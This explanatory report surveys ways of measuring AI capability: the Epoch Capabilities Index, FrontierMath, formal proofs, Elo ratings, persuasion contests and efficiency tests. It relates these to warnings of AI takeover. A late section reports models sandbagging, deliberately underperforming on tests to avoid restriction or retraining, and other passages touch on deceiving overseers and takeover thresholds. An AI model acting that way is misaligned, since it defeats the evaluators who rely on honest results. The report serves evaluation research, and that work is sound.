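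A fixed training-compute threshold also corresponds to more capable models every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below both legal thresholds. Training operations also exclude the computation used to run the finished model. A company that runs thousands of copies on its research gets far more acceleration than one that runs a few, but the model's legal status is the same in both cases.

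## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Unlike training compute, benchmark scores measure what a model can do, and outsiders can check many of them. But each benchmark only distinguishes models within a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%, so a single test can rarely compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Several researchers have therefore tried to combine many benchmarks into one number.

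### The general factor in people and in AI

Combining scores makes most sense if they have something in common. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He suggested that a single general ability, *g*, explained this pattern. Psychologists now often look for *g* with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. This sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). It also helps predict people's education, job performance and health.

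The pattern doesn't prove that people have one general ability. Test scores would also rise and fall together if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them. On that view *g* is a useful summary, like a stock market index, and no single thing in the brain corresponds to it.

Krakauer looked for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but 58% of the possible scores are missing. The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation between these models, far more than it does in human test scores.

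Much of that is an effect of time, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as fifteen-year-olds do better than five-year-olds on nearly every test. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time, the figure fell to 77%.

Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies specialising. Each group has only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could explain much of the drop. A standard statistical test found no second factor in any group large enough to test.

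The evidence for trade-offs between abilities is weaker still, because subtracting the general factor itself produces negative correlations. Krakauer found that most of the correlations remaining after this subtraction were negative, and concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the five remainders have to roughly cancel out, so their correlations would average about −0.25 even without trade-offs, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

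A general factor among AI models also isn't the same as *g*. It describes how models differ from one another, and most have similar designs and learned from similar text. They can all share a weakness, such as poor vision, that hardly affects the factor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known combined score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

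$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

where:

- $C$ is the model's capability.
- $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. The slope is steep if all the questions are about equally hard.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

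METR's time horizon uses the same curve, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

The formula can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model only a hard one, and a third model both. Let both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test have a difficulty of 0.

1. The old model scores 73% on the easy test. The logistic curve reaches 73% one unit above a test's difficulty, so the old model's capability is 1.
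2. The third model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 2.
3. The third model scores 27% on the hard test, which means it is one unit below that test's difficulty. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 3.
4. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3.

The new model is two units above the old one, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy test.

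In practice the slopes are also unknown, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer results because so few results provide too little overlap.

One number per model predicts benchmark scores surprisingly well. The formula explained about 86% of the variation in scores that were not used to fit it. It did worse where companies seem to have different priorities. For example, Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a software-engineering benchmark and lower than predicted on a benchmark that involves identifying where a photograph was taken.

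The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The method treats each benchmark's average score as one data point, even when the benchmark contains 16,000 questions, so splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its influence without adding information. But when Ho and colleagues left out random sets of benchmarks, their estimate of yearly progress usually stayed within about 20% of the original.

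### Scores in late 2026

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum.

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 125 (converted from Ho and colleagues' units) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
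| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2's score is a record. The scores in the table come from different dates, and Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds results, so a model's score can move by a point or two even if the model hasn't changed. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in an early comparison with GPT-6 Astra and 166 in October.

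Epoch AI also calculates scores for individual fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering.

Epoch AI fits the index to models and not to people, so no score on it marks human level. One independent reworking in 2026 split the index into four abilities and added human results. It found that the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and were about level with skilled generalists at long tasks. On unfamiliar puzzles, they had probably passed average people but not experts. But four of the ten runs put the human groups in somewhat different positions, which moved the predicted dates for overtaking them by months or years.

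### Ten abilities of an educated adult

A combined score can also be based on a classification of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

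| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This scale ends at human level because Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to measure what one highly proficient person can do, not the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people. GPT-5 already gets all 10 points for mathematics, and a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same score. The scale is useful below human level because it shows which abilities are missing, but it can't distinguish between levels above that.

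Adding up the points can also hide a serious weakness. An AI that got zero for storing memories and full marks for everything else would score 90%, even though it could never learn anything lasting from its work. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that such a total lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing the score for each ability with it.

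A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, is lowered more by weak scores than an ordinary average is. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses one to combine ten measures, including planning, tool use and economic output. If an AI scores 100% on nine equally weighted abilities and 10% on the tenth, the ordinary average is 91% and the geometric mean is 79%. But a single zero reduces the geometric mean to zero, so it would give GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score in the table above and hide all the progress between them.

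Neither kind of average shows how close an AI is to being able to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AIs that could cause a pandemic, wage cyberwar, sustain themselves or run AI research alone, and say that such systems could come before or after AGI.

### How the assumed curve sets the spacing

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. If so, Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 is a bigger advance than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That comparison requires an interval scale, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. The main objection to the index is that its intervals are assumed rather than derived from the data.

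The method assumes that a logistic curve relates capability to benchmark score. If four models score 27%, 50%, 88% and 99.9% on the same benchmark, the scores rank them, but the sizes of the capability gaps between them depend on the curve. A normal curve, the usual alternative in psychology, has almost the same S shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The table shows the size of each gap under the three curves, counting the gap between 27% and 50% as one unit.

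| Step | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 99.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

The logistic and normal curves nearly agree up to 88%. The last step, above 88%, is about 60% larger on the logistic curve than on the normal curve, and almost ten times larger than on the straight line. We can't tell from the scores which of the three is right. Ho and colleagues found that the straight line predicted benchmark results about as well as the logistic curve.

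The problem becomes extreme at exactly 100%, which the logistic curve reaches only at an infinite distance, so the calculation has to treat a perfect score as slightly lower. Treating it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above a benchmark with a slope of 1, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. In 2026, Epoch AI changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). In November, Tim H pointed out that the new version depends on the value used in place of 100% (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

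Harder benchmarks reduce the problem. If the best models always have some tests on which they score between 20% and 80%, their positions depend mostly on the part of the curve where the logistic and normal versions agree. This works only while people can keep writing harder tests.

IQ has the same weakness. Traditional IQ tests rank people and then place the ranks on a normal curve with an average of 100. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the test's designers defined it that way, and nobody has shown that both represent the same difference in intelligence.

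### Benchmarks written for current models

The second part of the objection is that benchmark designers want tests that separate today's best models, so the tests change along with the models they measure.

Suppose AI progress slows down, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of difficulty than the last. A small improvement then lifts scores from 10% to 90%, and progress looks as fast as ever. The slope $\alpha$ should correct for this, because a narrow benchmark gets a steep slope, so a large rise in its score counts as a small gain in capability. But the correction works only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

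New benchmarks can also favour the strengths of new models. Many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. The new benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Both changes could explain part of the 2024 speed-up described in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

A smooth trend on the index isn't evidence that the spacing between scores is right. If we replace each model's score with its rank, the chart looks almost the same, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks are a bad way to measure how fast AI is improving, because the same improvement raises the top rank by one if a company releases it as a single model and by a hundred if the company releases it as a hundred small updates.

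Even a scale that perfectly measured how well a system answers benchmark questions might not measure its capability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Converting the scores to odds (3 to 2 and 2 to 3) gives a ratio of 2.25, which is no more believable as a measure of how much better they are. Chess ratings avoid this problem because being good at chess mostly means winning games, whereas being good at research involves much more than answering questions about it.

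### The same progress on two axes

The index and METR's time horizon are the two most widely shared charts of AI progress, and they seem to conflict. The index rises in a roughly straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while the time horizon rises ever more steeply, which suggests explosive progress.

The capability score and the time horizon mostly show the same progress on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of a model's time horizon, explaining about 85% of the variation among models they had set aside for testing. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At 5 points per doubling, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months.

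The same thing happens in METR's own data. The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete has risen in fairly straight lines, and each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of roughly 6 percentage points. Plotting the time horizon in hours instead gives an exponential curve.

It isn't obvious whether capability is better measured in hours of time horizon or in doublings of it. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. If hours measure capability directly, that step was larger than all earlier AI progress combined. In doublings, it was 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The measure in doublings seems more reasonable, because Opus 4.6 was a minor update.

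One possible explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder. A mathematics graduate might take an hour over a problem that would take a good school pupil weeks of study, but few people would call the graduate a hundred times better at mathematics. If this explanation is right, the exponential curve mostly reflects how people's working time depends on difficulty, and progress in ability may be closer to a straight line. Hours could still be the better unit for economic questions, since employers pay for time.

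### What survives the objection

Stretching a scale unevenly doesn't change the order of the models on it, so the claim that Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-5 is as well supported as before, at least for the kinds of task in the benchmarks. The order is less certain when two models have close scores. For example, Astra and Fable 5.1 swap places in software engineering.

Predictions based on the score also don't require a point on the index to always mean the same amount of capability, because they convert the score back into something observable. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is 16 points above GPT-5's. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that is 3.2 doublings, which would raise GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours to about 33 hours. That is close to the working week that METR estimated in November, though the match is partly luck because METR was using different tasks by then.

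Some comparisons over time require only that the score rank models correctly. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model with publicly available weights is about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models were six or seven months earlier. Stretching the scale would change the scores of equally capable models by the same amount, so the delay in months would stay the same.

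Whether a model is ahead of a trend can also depend on the scale used to fit the trend. Fable 5.2 is above the straight line fitted to earlier reasoning models, and it would still be above that line if we stretched the scale unevenly, because the line would stretch too. But a straight line fitted to the earlier models on the stretched scale might have predicted a different score. The claim that a model is ahead of a trend is safest when the forecast covers only a few months.

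Many capability thresholds only require a scale that ranks models in order. A company could promise to repeat its safety tests on any model that scores higher than all those it has already tested, or to restrict a model once it completes half of a set of hacking tasks. Both rules work even if equal differences in score don't reflect equal differences in capability.

A threshold based on the speed of progress, such as Anthropic's test for a doubling of the normal rate, also needs equal intervals. A claim that AI is halfway to being able to take over would need both equal intervals and a known score for takeover.

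Nobody has such a score. The general index would be a poor basis for one because it leaves out much of what a takeover requires, and even much of what an ordinary job requires. The index's two top-scoring models, for example, both fell short in Hong's tests on real work. A threshold for cyberattacks could instead use Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity score, which includes many hacking benchmarks that the general index omits. Evaluators could set the threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring model that breaks into a realistic test network, then assume every higher-scoring model can do the same until tests show otherwise.

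## Testing systems that outperform the people who test them

A threshold based on a test score is useful only while some systems still fail the test. People normally write the questions, provide a human score for comparison and mark the answers. Each of these jobs gets harder once a system knows the subject better than they do.

### How FrontierMath ran out

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI designed to stay difficult for a long time. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), the first three tiers contain 300 research-level problems that can take experts hours or days, and the fourth contains another 50. OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

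The first language models to try the questions solved less than 2% of them, Scientific American reported. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a best score of 24% after OpenAI's o3 model and 40.7% for 2025 as a whole. When the record reached 50%, the makers expected the benchmark to saturate within a year or two, meaning that the best systems would all score too close to the maximum to tell apart (Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation, *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*). By September 2026 the best score was 94% (Benjamin Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the fourth tier.

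The last few points of a test score mean little, because some of the official answers may be wrong. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously allows for 10%. If 3% of a test's answers are wrong, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly scores 97%, and so does a system that could solve far harder problems.

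Human performance was always a rough baseline. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which eight teams, made up of about forty strong students and subject experts, each had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but fell short of the teams' combined score, so whether it was above human level depended on which score was used. Mathematicians were already struggling to write questions that o4-mini couldn't answer.

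Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that classic reasoning tests used text-only questions, answers that were easy to mark, and tasks that experts could do in a few hours. It recommends giving up at least one of these features, or the requirement that experts beat the AI. Adding pictures can still make a test hard for models. When Epoch AI's staff photographed the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, the best models got about 40% right. But a test like this finds skills where models are still below human level, and doesn't measure how far they exceed it in others. Longer tasks could measure that, though METR has already had trouble finding enough of them.

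Evaluators can also use judges from institutions that already assess human work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and a law review or a scientific conference could do something similar. This method stops working when the judges can no longer understand the submissions.

### Answers that a computer can check

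Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can take years. If a program can check the answer, evaluators can set tasks that nobody knows how to do.

Optimization tasks can measure improvement beyond human performance. The AlgoTune benchmark, for example, measures how much AI can speed up numerical programs, and a model that beats the best human version can still improve its score. As with other benchmarks, equal gains in score may not reflect equal gains in ability, since a second doubling of speed may be much harder than the first.

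Mathematical proofs can also be checked by computer if the author writes them in a language such as Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use this to test AI on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems as the most difficult and interesting, and expected a human solution to any of them to merit a paper in a high-level journal. The check works as follows:

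1. Each conjecture has a fixed statement in Lean, which people have compared with the original problem.
2. The model submits a proof of the conjecture or of its opposite.
3. A program called Comparator confirms, in an isolated environment, that the model has proved exactly that statement without adding assumptions.
4. Lean's kernel, the small core program that enforces the rules of logic, checks every step again.

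Human judgement matters only in the first step, so the people running the test don't need to understand the proof. This was essential for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof released in November was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

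Requiring a formal proof can make a model look weaker than it is. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a well-known Erdős problem in geometry, its written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the later formal version, written in Lean, took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A model with the right idea could fail such a test because the money allotted for it ran out before the formal proof was finished.

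### What an open problem shows about level

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats an AI's solution to a famous open problem as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. Such a solution doesn't show that AI is better than people at mathematics in general, because open problems are by definition the ones people have failed to solve.

Suppose a field has 100 problems, of which people can solve 60 and an AI can solve 60, and the AI is no more likely to solve a problem if people can solve it too. The 40 that people can't solve remain open, and the AI solves 24 of them. This makes it look superhuman, but people could also solve 24 of the 40 problems that the AI can't.

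A test by First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, has the opposite bias, since people had already solved every problem in it. In October, five AI systems had 24 hours to work on ten research problems whose solutions took at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine. Because a computer couldn't mark the answers, thirty experts met for two days to do it. Together, the two kinds of test suggest that AI can do much of what research mathematicians do, and a few things they haven't been able to do.

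Adamczewski and Bloom summarise several objections Terence Tao has raised to using announced proofs as evidence of ability. One is that "successes are announced and failures are not", so outsiders don't know the success rate. The rate was low when Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models under controlled conditions, giving each model one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

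Another objection is that people may have helped. Mowshowitz reports that Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what Claude and an expert can do together, but leaves open whether Claude could have found the approach alone or Alpöge could have finished without it.

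It can also be unclear whether a result measures one system or thousands. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about a hundred years of total running time (Live Science (2026), *Why would you ruin your career?*). The combined result may be the right one for judging takeover risk, since an AI attempting a takeover would also use many copies. The source of the solution's main idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies seeing that work.

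Mathematics is also only one field, and it suits AI unusually well because a model can try thousands of proofs and have a computer reject the bad ones, losing only time. Someone planning a coup can't test the plan thousands of times first. Even within mathematics, these tests measure how well a model solves problems, not how well it chooses them, which some mathematicians consider harder. Solving a few conjectures is therefore far from enough to make a system an ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it.

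### Games between machines

In a game, the opponent sets the difficulty, so nobody has to write harder questions as the players improve. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. It predicts player A's average score against player B as

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings expect to score 0.5 per game. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

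After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number, often 20, multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected scores. A player rated 200 points above their opponent gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat, so the ratings settle where expected scores match results.

Elo ratings can extend far above human level. A program that wins every game against humans is at least several hundred points ahead of them, but engineers can't tell from those games how large the gap is. They can find out by having the program play slightly weaker programs, which play still weaker ones, down to programs that people can sometimes beat.

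This method fails when the players become nearly perfect. The best chess engines almost never make a losing mistake from the normal starting position, so nearly all their games are draws. Suppose an engine makes such a mistake in 2% of its games. Even a perfect opponent would win only those games and draw the rest, for an average score of 0.51, which corresponds to a rating lead of just 7 points. The perfect player might understand chess far more deeply than the engine, but its rating would be only slightly higher.

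Engine tournaments therefore start from positions that favour one side and have each engine play both sides. This produces more wins and losses, but it measures how well an engine exploits or defends against an advantage that neither engine would allow the other in a normal game.

Handicaps are another way to measure the gap. In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts. According to a quotation in Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, top players thought they were one or two stones below perfect play until they played AlphaGo, and then revised their estimate to about three or four. Experts in other fields could also be wrong about how much better than them it is possible to be.

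Most abilities that matter for a takeover have no standard game in which systems can compete. Hacking comes closest, since one system can attack a network while another defends it. Scientific research has no opponent, and an Elo rating from one game is weak evidence of how a system would do in another.

### Contests with experts

A more direct approach is to have AI and human experts attempt the same task and measure the result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this for persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

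The human persuaders included the best of 1,154 contestants in an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. The persuaders also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations before.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
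|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The last row compares them with the AI in the same experiment. By that comparison, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching. In the first two experiments, no estimate for an individual human was higher than the AI's average.

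In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 6.6 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. In Bostrom's terms, this looks like superhuman speed with roughly expert quality. The distinction matters for understanding the AI, but less for defending against it, because a hostile AI won't be limited to human speed.

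The experiments tested only short text conversations with paid volunteers who didn't know the persuader. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Politicians and experienced negotiators might do better than debaters, especially face to face. The experiments also didn't test riskier requests, such as asking an engineer to release a dangerous AI.

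This design is useful for testing above human level because the outcome provides the score. An evaluator can count opinions changed or money raised without understanding why the AI's arguments worked. But such tests are possible only where failure does little harm and results arrive quickly, so evaluators can't compare skill at planning wars or coups by running hundreds of them.

### Efficiency relative to people

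Yudkowsky's terms on Arbital describe levels of ability in one field by how people would fare against the system or alongside it.

| Term | Meaning | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Par-human | sometimes wins and sometimes loses against people | a home chess computer in 1991 against a strong amateur |
| Superhuman | always wins | computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | human advice doesn't improve its choices | computer chess around 2016 |
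| Optimal | nothing could do better | computer checkers in 2007 |

The levels don't always come in this order. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an optimal program for that game isn't superhuman. A chess program might win every game but occasionally make moves that a master can see are wrong, which would make it superhuman but not efficient. Arbital includes a request for evidence that human help had stopped improving chess programs by 2016, so that date is uncertain.

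An efficient system can make mistakes, but people can't predict them. Share prices are a familiar comparison. A company's price may turn out to be much too high, but an ordinary investor has no reliable way to tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. If a system estimates some quantity $X$ as $\hat{X}$, its estimates are efficient relative to people when

$$\mathbb{E}[X-\hat{X}\mid H]=0$$

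where $H$ is everything the people know, including the system's estimate. On average, they then expect no error in either direction. For choices, the equivalent condition is that people who know what the system chose can't name an alternative that they should expect to turn out better.

Testing for efficiency doesn't require a scale of intelligence, only a check of whether people can improve on the system. Efficiency also matters for safety, because a safeguard that works only if the AI misses an opportunity that people can see is useless against an AI that is efficient in that field. But efficiency is a single threshold, so two systems can both be efficient relative to people even if one is far more capable.

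To test for efficiency, an evaluator could let experts see each of the AI's decisions and change any they think are wrong, then compare the results with and without the changes. The experts have to make their changes before the outcome is known, because almost any mistake looks obvious afterwards. If their changes helped 55% of the time and hurt 45%, the evaluator would need nearly 800 changed decisions for an 80% chance of detecting such a small advantage.

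Forecasting is a good place to try this because predictions can eventually be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people with exceptional forecasting records. Parity would make AI par-human relative to some of the best forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. If such teams reliably beat the AI alone, the AI isn't efficient. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer.

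Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, ran a similar test on market prices. On ForecastBench, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and then give their own forecast. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by August 2026 beat the price by more than luck could explain. Without the correction, about 26 of them would appear to beat even a perfectly efficient price at the 5% significance level. An evaluator could run the same test with an AI's forecasts in place of the market's.

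The leading systems of late 2026 are clearly not efficient in general, because anyone who has seen them fail at simple questions about pictures can predict more mistakes of the same kind. They may be efficient in narrower fields, and a system could become efficient at hacking or AI research while people were still correcting its mistakes in other fields.

### Why a measured level can be too low

A success shows that a system can do a task, but a system may fail only because the evaluator set up the test badly. The result can depend on the instructions, the software around the model and how much computation the model is allowed to use.

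In First Proof's October test, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, academic software that uses the same model more extensively, solved nine for $1,888. On the Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom raised Astra's total from two to five through further attempts with larger budgets and different software settings. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. In one case, the successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384, so a test that stopped at $300 would have missed both.

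By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Two months earlier, a reader of the official results might reasonably have concluded that only a few were within reach. Some of the later successes may have come from stronger models or human help, but a $300 test was a poor guide to what a well-funded company could do.

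More worryingly, a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments, models have lowered their scores in a chosen subject when instructed to. Some have also done so without instruction, after learning that a high score would lead their developers to restrict or retrain them. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test. These findings don't show that sandbagging is common in ordinary evaluations, but a model that hid it well would leave little evidence.

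Evaluators can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, such as failing easy questions but answering harder ones of the same kind. They can also train the model briefly on correct answers. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had the ability already. Both methods are harder to use above human level, because people may not know the correct answers or which questions should be easy. Where a program can check the results, evaluators can still train the model by rewarding success and see how far its score rises. For abilities such as long-term planning or deceiving its overseers, they may have no way to tell whether the model is doing its best.

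## Would the intermediate levels last months or years?

METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Greenblatt's definition of takeover capability allows people a few months to intervene. If AI went from human level to takeover capability in six weeks, even a perfect scale would give almost no useful warning.

People who expect a sudden change may have different things in mind. AI's ability could jump, so that one model is near human level and the next is far above it. Ability could also grow continuously, but so fast that each level lasts only a few weeks. Or it could grow continuously and fairly slowly while AI's effects change suddenly.

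Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares use nuclear fission to illustrate sudden effects in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A chain reaction can go from dying out to running away with a small change in the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If that number is 0.99, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. If it is 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion.

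On a graph of capability over time, a jump would appear as a gap and fast growth as a steep line. Capability growing at an ordinary rate could also have sudden effects when it crossed a threshold, and evaluators would miss these unless they already knew where the threshold was.

### Apes, people and unknown thresholds

Yudkowsky's best-known argument that AI would pass through these levels quickly comes from human evolution. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. That difference evolved in a few million years, a short time for evolution, yet only humans have been to the moon. If each further gain in intelligence had required far more brain tissue or far more time, evolution should have slowed down on the way from apes to people. Yudkowsky sees no sign that it did, and concludes that AI might also need only modest improvements to go from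 well below people to well above them.

In the newer version, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise how little anyone knows about the threshold. Humans may have crossed it by learning to communicate, by grasping abstract ideas, or because several abilities became good enough at about the same time. AI might be missing something else, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. Since nobody knows which change mattered in humans, nobody can tell how close a model is to a similar threshold.

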